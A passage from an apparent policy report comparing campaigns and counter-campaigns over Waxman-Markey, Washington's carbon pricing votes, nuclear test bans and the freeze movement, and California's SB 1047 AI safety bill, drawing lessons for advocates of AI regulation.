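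The coal industry also targeted individual representatives. Its trade association, the American Coalition for Clean Coal Electricity, paid a public relations firm, the Hawthorn Group, to generate opposition from community groups. Two weeks before the House vote, Hawthorn hired Bonner and Associates to collect letters. Mother Jones' *Inside Bonner’s Climate Letter Forgeries* (2009) reports that Hawthorn named seven Democrats who might vote no and asked for five letters from each one's district, from groups such as veterans, older people and minorities. Bonner's temporary staff called these groups with a script about stopping utility bills from doubling, and earned bonuses for the letters they collected. The script never mentioned the coal industry.

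A temp forged 13 of the 58 letters that Bonner sent to Congress. Five carried the name of a local branch of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation. Another bore the signature of a dead official from a women's group whose local branch had closed, according to The Hill's *Coal group, grassroots firm knew of forged letters before climate vote*. The coal association knew about the forgeries two days before the vote, but nobody told the representatives until afterwards. Edward Markey, the bill's co-author, also led the House investigation. In his *Statement of Chairman Edward J. Markey* (2009), he blamed the firms' lack of checks more than the dishonest temp.

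There is no sign that the forgeries changed the result. Of the three representatives who received them, one voted for the bill, and it passed without the votes of the other two. The 45 letters that Bonner's staff did not forge may deserve more attention, because a caller paid by the letter has little reason to check that a pensioners' club understands what it is signing. Bonner's work was also a small part of the effort. Its invoice was for $43,500, while the coal association paid Hawthorn nearly $3 million in 2009 for outreach to community groups.

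### How much lobbying hurt the bill

Companies spent more than $700 million lobbying for or against Waxman-Markey, more than on any other policy between 2000 and 2016. In 2019 the economists Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode estimated how that spending had affected the bill's chances. Gabbatiss (2019) explains their method in *Lobbying against key US climate regulation ‘cost society $60bn’, study finds*.

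Meng and Rode first had to establish which companies expected to gain from the bill and which expected to lose. Companies' public statements are a poor guide to that, so they used share prices and a prediction market. While Congress was considering the bill, people could bet on whether it would pass, and the price of the bet gave a running estimate of the probability. If a company's shares tended to fall when that probability rose, investors expected the bill to hurt the company, and the size of the fall showed how badly. General Electric, for example, stood to gain, while Marathon Oil, Ford, Walmart and Boeing stood to lose. Companies with more at stake spent more on lobbying.

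Meng and Rode put these figures into a game-theoretic model of companies spending money to move a policy in their favour. Spending by companies that stood to lose from the bill moved the odds more than similar spending by those that stood to gain. The bill had a 42% chance of becoming law with the lobbying and 55% without it, according to the University of Chicago's *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value*. Earlier research had valued the climate damage that the bill would have prevented at $467 billion. Meng and Rode took 13% of that, about $60 billion, as the cost of the lobbying to society.

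The estimate depends on the model, and nobody can check it against a Congress without lobbyists. It covers only publicly traded companies, which did about 86% of the spending. McMahon, in *The Lobbying Against One Bill Cost All Of Us $60 Billion*, adds that Meng and Rode could not rule out the influence of other events, including the BP oil spill, the rise of the Tea Party (a conservative protest movement) and the death of Senator Edward Kennedy, which left the Democrats without their 60th seat. Lobbying records also omit advertisements and most of what firms like Hawthorn do, so the whole counter-campaign may have lowered the bill's chance of passing by more than 13 points. The bill must also have had other weaknesses, since its chance was only 55% before any lobbying.

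Meng and Rode suggest that the next bill should give more free allowances to the companies that would otherwise fight it hardest.

### An inside deal without outside support

The people who designed Waxman-Markey had already tried something similar. The US Climate Action Partnership, a coalition of chief executives and large environmental organisations, bargained for two years over who would get allowances and published its blueprint in January 2009. Skocpol thinks relying on this bargain was the mistake. A company could negotiate good terms inside the partnership and still belong to a trade association that attacked the result. The environmental organisations had no such alternative, because campaigning for a tougher bill would have made the deal collapse, so they kept making concessions.

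She compares the climate effort with health insurance reform, which became law in March 2010 under the same president and Congress and in the same weak economy. The health reformers had a national network, Health Care for America Now, whose leading members each contributed two staff and at least $500,000 in resources. When the Democrats lost their 60th Senate seat in January 2010, local groups in the network pressed nervous representatives to pass the bill. The climate campaigners had plenty of money but no equivalent network. One campaign spent about $50 million on advertisements promising "Better Jobs, Less Pollution, and More Security" but did not explain what a family would get from the bill, while opponents ran advertisements about what a family would pay.

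One weakness in the comparison is that the Senate passed the health bill with Democratic votes alone, in December 2009, when the party still had 60 seats. A climate bill would have lost Democrats from coal and oil states and needed Republicans to replace them. Skocpol herself puts much of the blame on the Republican Party's move to the right, and by 2010 no Republican senator would support any version. Local organisers might have kept a few Democrats in favour, but it is hard to see how they would have found 60 votes.

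Grist's *Why the climate bill failed* objects that the campaigners always knew the partnership was not enough and tried to build wider support, but did it badly. It concedes that many environmental groups with strong local networks stayed out because the bill did not excite them. This supports Skocpol's argument, since the compromises that kept companies in the partnership probably put those groups off. A second Grist article, *What Theda Skocpol gets right about the cap and trade fight*, blames the summer of 2009, when opponents repeated "cap-and-tax" for months at town hall meetings and on the radio and advocates barely replied. Three years later, supporters of Proposition 29 in California similarly failed to answer an attack.

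Skocpol and the two economists can both be right about why the bill failed, but their advice conflicts, because allowances given to hostile companies cannot also fund benefits that households would notice and defend.

### Two carbon prices that Washington's voters rejected

In November 2016 Washington became the first US state to vote on a carbon tax. The measure, Initiative 732, came from a small group led by the economist Yoram Bauman. The tax would have started at $15 a ton and gradually risen to $100. To attract moderates and conservatives, the measure would have returned the money through a one-percentage-point cut in the sales tax, payments to low-paid workers and lower taxes on manufacturers.

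The state's main climate coalition, made up of environmental organisations, unions and social justice groups, wanted to spend the money on clean energy and poorer communities. Its members also feared the measure would lose revenue and felt Bauman had not consulted them. Talks on a compromise failed. Most of the coalition then opposed the measure or, like the Sierra Club, declined to support it (Anderson, Marinescu and Shor, 2019, *Can Pigou at the Polls Stop Us Melting the Poles?*). The state Democratic Party also opposed it.

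The tax lost by 59.25% to 40.75%. Industry money cannot explain much of the loss, because supporters outspent opponents by $3.2 million to $1.4 million, although Seattle Weekly reports a late burst of hostile advertising. The measure had led by 8 points in an October poll, with about 40% support. According to the pollster, 96% of the voters then undecided voted no.

Two years later the coalition wrote its own measure, Initiative 1631. It called its carbon charge a fee and would have put 95% of the revenue into clean energy, water and forest projects, with the rest for local communities. This time the environmental groups were united, and supporters spent $16.4 million. Opponents told voters that the "fee" was a $2.3 billion energy tax. They spent $31.6 million, of which $26.5 million came from three oil companies, BP, Phillips 66 and Andeavor. The initiative lost by 56.6% to 43.4%.

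With a united coalition and a different use of the money, the fee did 2.7 points better than the tax, despite facing more than twenty times as much opposition spending. We cannot tell how much better it would have done without that spending. Anderson and colleagues compared results in about 6,000 voting precincts and found that the fee did 3.3 points better than the tax in liberal precincts and 0.7 points worse in conservative ones. Ideology, measured by votes on twelve other ballot questions, accounted for about 90% of the differences between precincts. The movement had split in 2016 over how to use the revenue, but that choice changed few votes in either direction. In their projections for other states, the fee won a majority only in Vermont, with 50.2%, and Vermont does not hold such votes.

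### How early support shrinks

In a 2018 national survey, 68% of Americans favoured making fossil fuel companies pay a carbon tax. To find out why support is so much lower in actual votes, Anderson and colleagues surveyed nearly 4,000 people online on election day 2018 and the day before. Washingtonians read the wording of Initiative 1631 and said how they would vote. People in other states read the same wording and said how they would vote if it were on their own state's ballot. Support was 20 points lower in Washington than among people of similar ideology and background elsewhere, but there was no such gap on 11 other environmental policies.

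Anderson and colleagues attribute the 20 points to Washington's two real campaigns. The respondents were paid online volunteers, not a random sample, and the method would also capture any other reason Washingtonians had to dislike carbon taxes in particular. But when the team repeated the calculation for each of the other 49 states, they found no gap as large. The result does not show how much of the drop came from the opponents' arguments and how much from the caution people feel when a vote counts.

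Jarvis (2013), in *Where Did They Go?*, used California polls from 1997 to 2010 to test the common belief that support for a ballot proposition falls during the campaign, and found the belief surprisingly accurate. A later version of the study, *Who Changes Their Minds?*, reports a correlation of only 0.32 between support in the first poll and the final vote, so the first poll accounts for about a tenth of the variation in results.

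Campaign spending affects how fast initiatives lose support. A study of Californian initiatives from 1976 to 2004, described by CalMatters, found that measures lost support twice as fast when opponents outspent supporters by more than two to one as when supporters outspent opponents by that much. Anderson and colleagues cite Californian data in which initiatives that start at 51% and face opponents with twice the money finish at 40%. Support does not always fall. In Washington, 63% of initiatives since 1992 have lost support during the campaign, according to the pollster Stuart Elway, so more than a third have not. California's Proposition 56 gained support.

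Most of this evidence comes from ballot measures, and a carbon price or a cigarette tax has an obvious cost for opponents to attack. A law requiring AI companies to test their systems would not appear as a charge on household bills, so its support might fall less. Even so, a poll that presents only the advocates' case for AI restraint records opinion before the opposing campaign, which is when these proposals lost support.

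### The 2021 law and the repeal vote

Washington's Democratic-controlled legislature passed a carbon price in 2021 without a public vote, after voters had twice rejected one. The Climate Commitment Act, proposed by Governor Jay Inslee, sets a falling cap on emissions, requires large emitters to hold allowances and spends the proceeds on climate and transport projects. It took effect in 2023. Brian Heywood, a hedge-fund manager, then paid for an initiative to repeal it, according to Hu in *Washington voters uphold the state's pioneering climate law*.

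*Washington ballot initiatives lose ground with voters in new poll* (Sowersby, 2024) reports that support for repeal fell from 41% of voters in May 2024 to 30% in early September, while opposition rose from 31% to 46%. Part of the swing came from a change in the question. The May poll was taken before the ballot wording existed, while the September poll, of only 403 voters, used that wording and also told people how repeal would affect state programmes. In November, repeal was losing by 62% to 38% when the Associated Press called the result with about 60% of ballots counted (Washington Examiner, *Washingtonians vote to keep ‘cap-and-invest’ carbon reduction program*, 2024).

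### Why the law held where the proposals fell

The best-supported explanation is the default option. Unsure voters tend to vote no, and in 2024 a no vote kept the carbon price. The 2016 tax and the 2024 repeal went from early poll to final count in nearly the same way:

| Measure | Poll: yes | Poll: no | Poll: undecided | Vote: yes | Vote: no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon tax, 2016 (October poll) | about 40% | about 32% | about 28% | 41% | 59% |
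| Repeal of the carbon law, 2024 (May poll) | 41% | 31% | 28% | 38% | 62% |

In both contests the yes side finished close to where it had started, and almost all the undecided voters seem to have voted no. These are only two contests, and the polls were taken at different stages of the campaign, but the pattern matches the longer Californian record. The Senate's 60-vote rule gave opponents of Waxman-Markey a similar advantage, though it would also have protected the bill from repeal if it had become law.

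The "no" side does not always win, however. Heywood's group also put a measure on the 2024 ballot to stop the state from phasing out natural gas, and it passed narrowly. The measure offered voters a way to keep something they already had at home, so voters may default to the life they are used to more than to voting "no".

Visible benefits are a plausible second cause. The law had raised $2.3 billion by 2024, which paid for free public transport for young people, electric school buses and a $200 credit on the electricity bills of nearly 700,000 households. The credits arrived in September, and supporters of repeal called them a campaign tactic, the Missoula Current reports. In 2018 similar benefits were only promised, and Anderson and colleagues found that the average voter gave them little weight against an expected cost of $266 per person a year. But the September poll ended on the 6th,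 probably before most households had noticed the credit, and repeal was already far behind. In May, more than a year after the law took effect, more people wanted to repeal it than to keep it. The benefits may have influenced voters only once the campaign told them what they would lose.

An AI testing law would benefit from being the default too, but it would pay nothing to households. Its opponents could also promise medical and other gains from AI that nobody claimed for fossil fuels. Climatexai's *Notes from the other existential risk* points out this difference to AI safety advocates.

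Unity among advocates matters less than their 2016 quarrel might suggest, since a united coalition still lost by 13 points in 2018. The law did increase the number of organizations that would lose from its repeal. Washington's Office of Financial Management calculated that repeal would cancel $1.7 billion of spending authority in one year. That money was going to 37 state agencies and, through grants, to local governments, school districts and tribes.

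Money alone does not predict the results either, since the better-funded side lost in 2016 and won in 2018. Oil companies supplied more than four-fifths of the money against the 2018 fee, but Heywood, not the oil industry, financed the 2024 repeal campaign. That vote therefore did not test whether the law could survive the kind of spending the fee had faced.

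## Nuclear weapons: the test-ban campaign and the freeze campaign

The main opponents of the two largest American campaigns against nuclear weapons held office or advised people who did, whereas tobacco and oil companies were outside the government and fought advocates mostly with money. In the 1950s the opponents were weapons scientists and the leaders of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the agency that made and tested the bombs. In the 1980s the chief opponent was President Ronald Reagan. In both periods, opponents offered the public a different way to be safe from what it feared.

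### The campaign against fallout

In March 1954, radioactive ash from an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific fell on a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died months later. Open-air tests spread radioactive debris, or fallout, around the world, and people far from any test site began to worry about their children's health. In April 1957 Albert Schweitzer, a doctor and Nobel Peace Prize winner, appealed for an end to testing, and the chemist Linus Pauling followed in June with a petition. The Federation of American Scientists' *Test Ban* (1957) lists many other supporters, including the Japanese government, the World Council of Churches and British trade unions with more than 8 million members.

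Most of these groups stressed the danger to health. The federation mainly argued that an agreement on testing could lead to further agreements and eventually to disarmament. All of them supported the ban, but a policy that ended fallout without limiting the arms race would satisfy only those whose main concern was health.

### The "clean bomb" meeting

In June 1957 President Eisenhower's disarmament negotiator, Harold Stassen, was in London discussing a temporary halt to testing with the Soviet Union. On 24 June three physicists from the University of California went to the White House with Lewis Strauss, the AEC chairman, who opposed a halt. They were Ernest Lawrence, a Nobel laureate; Edward Teller, who had helped invent the hydrogen bomb; and Mark Mills, a weapons physicist. The physicists told Eisenhower that they could already build a hydrogen bomb with 95% less fallout and that further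 work would make the remaining fallout negligible. They strongly implied that this would take four or five more years of tests.

A hydrogen bomb uses a fission explosion to set off a fusion explosion, and most of the long-lasting fallout comes from fission. A "clean" bomb would get nearly all its power from fusion. The physicists used the danger of fallout as an argument for continued testing to develop such a bomb, which gave anyone who cared only about fallout a reason to oppose a ban.

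The idea appealed to Eisenhower. *Notes for Chapter Nineteen*, the source notes to a chapter of the weapons-scientist history *Brotherhood of the Bomb*, describes how he ended the 40-minute meeting by suggesting sharing the technology with "the other fellow", meaning the Soviet Union. Teller afterwards asked an aide to tell Eisenhower that this was a bad idea. Two days after the meeting, Eisenhower told reporters to expect "an absolutely clean bomb" within a few years.

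Weapons designers already knew that a clean bomb had serious problems. Herbert York, who ran the Livermore weapons laboratory, had calculated that it would weigh three to five times as much as a standard bomb, too much for the missiles then planned. Even a bomb without any fission would release neutrons that made the surrounding earth, air and water radioactive. Livermore was also developing a small, light hydrogen bomb for missiles, which would produce far more fallout. In *The President's News Conference* (26 March 1958), Eisenhower invited the United Nations to send scientists to watch a reduced-fallout explosion that summer. The laboratory's bomb weighed ten tons without its shielding, and Eisenhower cancelled the demonstration in July.

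The federation's members at Los Alamos, the other weapons laboratory, replied to the physicists within a month. They did not dispute the 95% figure. They wrote that the real choice was between a world with nuclear war and a world without it, and that whether bombs were clean or dirty mattered much less. This was a sound answer for people who wanted disarmament, but it offered less to those whose main worry was radioactive milk.

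The meeting did not make Eisenhower abandon the idea of a test halt. John Foster Dulles, his secretary of state, wrote to him afterwards urging him to keep his position, and two months later Eisenhower (1957), in *Statement by the President After Authorizing Inclusion of Nuclear Test Suspension*, offered a conditional halt of up to two years. One condition was an end to the production of bomb material, which the Soviet Union would not accept, and the London talks collapsed in September. That condition was part of a wider American position on disarmament, so the collapse is weak evidence of the physicists' influence. They had more visible success in public debate, where the press now discussed how clean a bomb could be.

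### New advisers and the 1958 moratorium

Eisenhower could not judge bomb designs himself, and he had heard mostly from scientists the AEC favoured. On 29 October 1957, a few weeks after the Soviet launch of Sputnik, he met Isidor Rabi, a Nobel-winning physicist who led a group of government science advisers. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of a Conference With the President* (1957), Rabi told him that accepting Teller's and Lawrence's views had been a great mistake. Eisenhower answered that he had seen them because a congressional committee asked him to, and that he thought they were eminent in their field.

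Rabi argued on military grounds, did not mention fallout, and asked only for a study. He said Soviet warheads probably had a weakness that early American ones had shared, and that the Soviets would find and fix it if they kept testing, so a halt would preserve the American lead. At the meeting, Strauss questioned the assumptions, and Eisenhower worried about how to explain a sudden reversal to the public and to allies.

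In November Eisenhower set up a science advisory committee that reported directly to him, led by James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Physics Today's *Eisenhower, scientists, and Sputnik* suggests that scientists may never have had a firmer influence on American policy than in the three years that followed.

The National Security Council asked for the study in January 1958. Hans Bethe, another leading physicist, ran it with people from the AEC, the Defense Department and the CIA, and they could not agree whether a halt would be a net military gain. Killian's committee then met for three days in Puerto Rico and supported a halt. The President's Science Advisory Committee (1959) reported concluding that a halt would leave the United States ahead for at least several years, while continued testing would not.

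The Soviet Union, which had just finished a series of tests, announced on 31 March that it would stop and called on the United States and Britain to do the same. The effect on allies alarmed Dulles. In *Letter From John Foster Dulles to Eisenhower* (1958), Dulles reported telling a meeting of advisers in April that without some move on arms the United States might lose Japan, Germany and Britain over the next few years. He asked whether better bombs were worth the "moral isolation of the United States". Earlier in the meeting, Strauss had argued that the danger lay in nuclear war, not in tests, and the Defense Department had also wanted to continue testing. Killian had doubted that marginal improvements justified five more years of tests.

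Protest and expert advice worked together. The campaigners and the Soviet announcement made testing politically damaging abroad, and the committee gave Eisenhower a military reason to stop. Without it, he would have had to overrule the AEC and the Pentagon in their own area of expertise.

That summer, scientists from both sides met in Geneva and agreed that they could detect violations of a ban. On 22 August, Eisenhower (1958) proposed negotiations in *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts* and offered to stop American tests for a year from the day talks began. The talks opened on 31 October. The Soviet Union carried out further tests in the first days of November, but the moratorium survived. It formally expired at the end of 1959, but neither country tested again until the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961. The United States followed two weeks later.

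### The 1963 treaty as a partial concession

While the experts were meeting in Geneva, opponents of a ban had worked out what they could concede. On 30 July 1958 the AEC's new chairman, John McCone, handed Dulles a message from Teller and Willard Libby, an AEC commissioner (State Department, 1958). Libby and Teller proposed that the United States either limit each side's fallout to a fixed amount a year or ban fallout beyond the test site, which would leave everyone free to test underground. This would remove "a most powerful objection to continued testing", they wrote. Otherwise, they warned, public opinion might force a complete halt.

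Dulles's staff disliked the plan, and Herter passed their objections to Killian in *Letter From Acting Secretary of State Herter*. They thought it would look like a retreat, would let the Soviet Union avoid inspection, and would do nothing to stop other countries from developing the bomb. Killian replied that the government should take the State Department's plan for a full suspension if it wanted to ease tensions or freeze Soviet weapons. The AEC's limit might be enough, he said, if the government wanted to keep developing weapons while partly answering public concern about fallout.

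Killian's second option is a partial concession. An opponent identifies the part of a problem that draws people to a campaign, fixes that part, and continues the activity the organisers wanted to stop. This strategy works best when the complaint that attracts supporters is narrower than the campaign's goal, as fallout was narrower than the arms race.

The government rejected the AEC's plan in 1958 but signed a similar treaty five years later. American tests in the autumn of 1958 had shown that the Geneva experts were too optimistic about detecting underground explosions, which can look like earthquakes on a seismograph. The American and Soviet governments then argued for years over how many inspections each would allow on its territory. By early 1963 the United States wanted seven a year and the Soviet Union offered no more than three. President Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev,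 settled for a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. To win over the military chiefs, Kennedy promised a vigorous programme of underground tests, and the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

American, Soviet and British tests in the open air ended and fallout declined, but testing continued. About two-thirds of the roughly 1,030 US nuclear tests took place after 1963. The campaign lost much of its membership once the most frightening part of the problem had gone. Governments did not conclude a treaty against all tests until 1996. The US Senate rejected it in 1999, and it has never come into force.

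The 1963 treaty was not a trick, because Kennedy had wanted a full ban and the dispute over inspections was real. Teller, who had proposed almost the same limits in 1958, testified against the treaty because it would prevent atmospheric tests for missile defence. The treaty also had large health benefits, and holding out for a full ban could have meant more years of fallout with no better result. But the campaigners lacked a way to keep their supporters interested in underground testing, which harmed nobody they could see.

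Advocates of AI restraint could face the same problem. If most of their supporters join because chatbots harm children, but the organisers want to stop companies from building superintelligence, a law on children's chatbots would satisfy most of the coalition.

### The freeze campaign

In 1980 Randall Forsberg, a defence researcher, wrote a short proposal for a freeze, under which the United States and the Soviet Union would both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. It became the programme of a new movement. Earlier arms control treaties were long and dealt with categories of missile that few voters could follow, but anyone could understand the freeze. It also covered the underground tests and new weapons that the 1963 treaty had allowed.

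Reagan's military build-up and his officials' talk of fighting a nuclear war helped the movement grow. In March 1982, 88% of the 180 Vermont town meetings that considered the freeze supported it. On 12 June, protesters marched from the United Nations to Central Park in New York. Macmillan's *Calling to Halt* puts the crowd at about 750,000 and the Nautilus Institute's *Freeze* (2012) at one million. That autumn ten states voted on the freeze and only Arizona rejected it, though in California it won just 52%. The votes were not binding, since a state cannot conduct arms negotiations.

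In a New York Times and CBS News poll of May 1982, 72% of Americans favoured a freeze, but most opposed one if the Soviet Union could cheat without detection or would end up ahead. The campaigners had made the freeze mutual because voters wanted verification and parity (rough equality between the two arsenals). But voters could not check for themselves whether the two sides were equal or whether satellites could count warheads, so much depended on whom they believed about Soviet strength, and a president had a great advantage over Forsberg on that subject.

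### The charge of foreign manipulation

The scholarly paper *The SDI a further challenge for the US anti nuclear movement* finds that the White House was slow to notice the American anti-nuclear movement. Until the end of 1981 it seemed more worried about European protests against new American missiles there, and it had to deal with the campaign at home only from the spring of 1982.

In the autumn Reagan began to say that people who wanted to weaken America were manipulating the freeze's sincere supporters. At a press conference in November a reporter asked whether he had evidence of foreign involvement. The Christian Science Monitor's *Reagan's remarks and a rebuttal* quotes him as answering, "Yes, there is plenty of evidence." He added that the overwhelming majority of those involved were sincere. According to a briefing paper in the Reagan Library, he also spoke of "foreign agents" sent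 to help "instigate" the movement and keep it going. One published source behind the charge was Barron's Reader's Digest article *The KGB's Magical War for 'Peace'*, which presented the freeze as part of a campaign by the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, to gain military superiority.

In July 1982 the House Intelligence Committee questioned the FBI about Soviet influence. Its report that December found no evidence that the Soviet Union directed the movement. The White House instead emphasised the report's support for Reagan's "careful and limited statement that there is influence", as deGraffenreid (1983) put it on 4 January 1983 in *Presidential Press Conference*, a memorandum for a White House spokesman. He cited FBI testimony about instructions that KGB officers had recently given, but advised against having the president say any more. An FBI assessment that the committee released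 in March concluded that the Soviets did not control or manipulate the movement and had no dominant role in it.

Soviet agents had tried to influence American peace groups, but there was no sign that they had created or steered the freeze. Reagan's wording covered both claims, so his staff could defend the weaker one when reporters challenged the stronger. The charge probably took up organizers' time and made them less respectable, but it does not seem to have lost the campaign many votes, since Reagan had already made it when most of the state measures passed on 2 November. Opponents have used a similar charge against advocates of AI restraint.

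### Missile defence as reframing

On 23 March 1983, while the House of Representatives was considering a freeze resolution, Reagan announced on television a research programme to build a missile shield. He called on scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The programme became the Strategic Defense Initiative, which critics called Star Wars.

Missile defence, like the clean bomb, offered a technical solution to the campaigners' fear. Teller had a part in both, and at a meeting in September 1982 he urged Reagan to pursue missile defence. The freeze campaign had objected that the United States kept building weapons that could destroy the world. Reagan now asked why Americans should rely on the threat of revenge when they might be able to stop the missiles. To answer him, campaigners had to argue that a shield might not work, that the other side could overwhelm it with more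 warheads, and that building one could make a first strike more tempting. These arguments were harder to explain than a freeze, and they meant opposing something that promised to protect people.

The speech was partly a political manoeuvre, but Reagan had also long disliked a policy that kept the peace by threatening mass death, and he continued to support the programme for years after the freeze campaign had faded. The House still passed the freeze resolution six weeks after the speech. The speech's main effect was to give people who feared nuclear war a reason to support the president.

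### Offers of deeper cuts

Reagan began making arms control offers before either the charge or the speech. In November 1981 he proposed the "zero option", under which the United States would cancel its new medium-range missiles in Europe if the Soviet Union scrapped its own. In May 1982, a month before the New York rally, he proposed that both sides cut their long-range ballistic missile warheads by about a third, and talks started at the end of June.

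These offers let Reagan say he wanted more than the campaigners did. He argued that a freeze would stop at existing levels, lock in a Soviet lead and remove Moscow's reason to bargain. The Soviet Union did not accept the terms, and some of Reagan's officials had expected it to refuse the zero option. The build-up continued during the talks. The partial concession of 1963 had immediately given the public something less than a full ban, whereas Reagan promised more than a freeze but needed an agreement he might never reach. In both cases, legislators could oppose the campaigners' demand and still claim to support arms control.

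### The House resolution and the 1984 election

In August 1982 the House rejected a freeze resolution by 204 votes to 202, in favor of one that backed Reagan's negotiating position. Democrats gained seats in November, and on 4 May 1983 the House passed a freeze resolution by 278 to 149, after opponents had amended it heavily. Under one amendment, the freeze would lapse unless arms reductions followed within a set time, which brought the text close to Reagan's argument that cuts mattered more than a halt.

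Three weeks later the House voted 239 to 186 to release money for the MX, a new missile with ten warheads. At least 80 members voted for both the freeze and the MX, which a freeze would have banned. The freeze vote carried little political risk for them, because the resolution could not force Reagan to do anything. The Senate rejected the freeze in October, 58 to 40.

The campaigners then turned to the 1984 presidential election, in which the Democratic candidate, Walter Mondale, supported a freeze. Reagan had softened his language about the Soviet Union in January, and the economy was growing. Reagan won 49 states and 59% of the vote. Polls still showed well over two-thirds of Americans in favour of a freeze, so many of its supporters must have voted for Reagan, who had opposed it. The freeze had wide support but low salience, and Reagan's offers gave those voters some reason to think he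 would deal with the problem anyway.

### Two readings of the outcome

On one reading, the political system absorbed the movement. Members of Congress backed a nonbinding resolution, the Democratic Party adopted the movement's slogan, and the president borrowed its language about the horror of nuclear war. Testing, production and deployment continued, and the new missiles began arriving in Europe in November 1983. After the 1984 election the campaign shrank, and in 1987 it merged with a disarmament group founded in the 1950s.

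On the other reading, the movement deserves some credit for what came later. In December 1987 Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty that eliminated their land-based medium-range missiles, which was essentially the zero option of 1981. A treaty cutting long-range weapons followed in 1991. Protest had pushed the administration to make public offers that it could not easily withdraw, and those offers still stood when a Soviet leader wanted to accept them.

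The dates support part of this second reading. The White House proposed the zero option while it was watching the protests in Europe, so the European movements have a better claim to credit for the 1987 treaty than the freeze does. The freeze has a stronger claim to credit for the offer of May 1982, which came just as the administration began to respond to the movement at home. But that offer did not produce a treaty by itself, and both agreements also needed Gorbachev, who took power in March 1985 with an economy that could hardly afford the arms race. Reagan's own dislike of nuclear weapons mattered too, and his defenders credit the military build-up.

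Missile defence, Reagan's most effective answer to the freeze, nearly prevented the treaties. He and Gorbachev came close to agreeing on enormous cuts at a summit in Reykjavik in October 1986. The talks broke down because Gorbachev wanted to confine missile defence research to the laboratory and Reagan refused. The 1987 treaty became possible only after Gorbachev agreed early that year to deal with the medium-range missiles separately.

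## California's SB 1047: a popular AI safety bill and a governor's veto

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to test them for catastrophic dangers before release. Most polls found a majority of Californians in favour. The Senate first passed the bill by 32 votes to 1. In late August the Assembly approved the final version by 48 to 16, and the Senate by 30 to 9. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, a milder bill by Wiener.

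### What the bill required

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million. According to Wiener, no publicly released model had used that much computing power by July 2024. A company that fine-tuned a covered model (trained it further on new data) took on a developer's duties only if the extra training cost more than $10 million.

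The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm", which meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, or mass casualties or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or from crimes that a model commits with little human supervision. Before training a model, a developer would have to protect it from theft, make sure it could be shut down, and publish a safety protocol with trade secrets removed. Before release, the developer would have to test whether the model could cause critical harm, and could not release it if it posed an unreasonable risk. From 2026 an outside auditor would check compliance every year, and developers would have 72 hours to report safety incidents to the attorney general.

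Wiener weakened the bill several times on its way through the legislature. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024) traces the main changes:

| Provision | Earlier versions | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Computing power alone | Computing power and a cost above $100 million |
| Safety standard | "Reasonable assurance" against critical harm | "Reasonable care" to prevent it |
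| Lying to the state | Perjury, a crime | Civil liability |
| Penalties for unsafe practices | Before any harm | After harm or an imminent threat |
| Shutdown duty | Wording that could include models already released to the public | Only models the developer controls |
| Regulator | A new Frontier Model Division | A nine-member board in an existing agency |

The change to the penalties mattered most. The AI company Anthropic asked for it, and Brookings concludes that it significantly reduced the bill's protection. The attorney general could still have fined a company up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30% for later violations, but only if the violation had hurt someone, damaged property or created an imminent threat. The final text does not attach that condition to court orders, so the state might still have been able to force a company to carry out its tests.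 After the change, Anthropic wrote that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs".

### Who opposed it

The opposition grew in June, after the Senate's first vote. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz used its podcast to urge listeners to call their Assembly members. ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation* reported that more than 140 technology companies signed an open letter written by the startup investor Y Combinator. Google and Meta also opposed the bill. Meta had a particular interest because it let anyone download its Llama models. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) told Newsom that the requirements were premature and would duplicate federal work. OpenAI said businesses might leave the state (Fortune, 2024).

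On 15 August eight Democratic members of Congress from California asked Newsom to veto the bill, in a letter organised by Zoe Lofgren, a representative from Silicon Valley. Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, came out against the bill on 16 August. The American Prospect could find no earlier case of her opposing a fellow Democrat's state bill in her decades in Congress. Lofgren had already written to Wiener, who replied on 11 August in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024) that he first heard of her concerns from her letter. Tobacco companies had likewise appealed to prime ministers when a health minister would not yield.

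Some of these endorsements also drew on others. *Lies and deception* says that Pelosi cited the members of Congress and Fei-Fei Li, a prominent Stanford computer scientist, and that OpenAI's letter then made few arguments of its own and cited Pelosi and the other representatives. Newsom received what looked like several independent judgements, but some of them rested on the same claims.

### The claims checked against the text

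The most alarming claim was that developers would go to jail. Early versions of the bill required a company to certify its model's risks under penalty of perjury, and Y Combinator's letter said developers could "go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse". That was false because perjury means knowingly stating something untrue, as Wiener (2024) pointed out in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, so an honest but wrong prediction would not count. Midha (2024) also said, in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, the edited text of the Andreessen Horowitz podcast, that developers would have to prove that nobody could misuse their models. At the time, the bill required "reasonable assurance" and stated that this did not mean full certainty.

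In a letter of 2 August, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) made a better argument. It said that officers would have to swear to estimates nobody can make precisely, and that their lawyers would tell them to list every conceivable danger, making the statements less useful. The final version of the bill dropped the perjury clause. Kohler and Klaus (2024), in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*, call the clause arguably extraneous and think it helped make the bill a target for criticism. The clause had added very little safety, since prosecutors seldom bring perjury cases, and had given opponents their most memorable line.

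Midha also predicted that the bill would leave open-source research "completely crushed". Developers of open models publish the trained parameters, so other people can run and alter copies that the developers cannot switch off. Li therefore argued that the shutdown rule would end open release. A June amendment limited the rule to copies, altered or not, under the developer's control, but another clause still mentioned "a covered model" without that limit. Brookings calls this claim ambiguous, and the August amendments removed the ambiguity.

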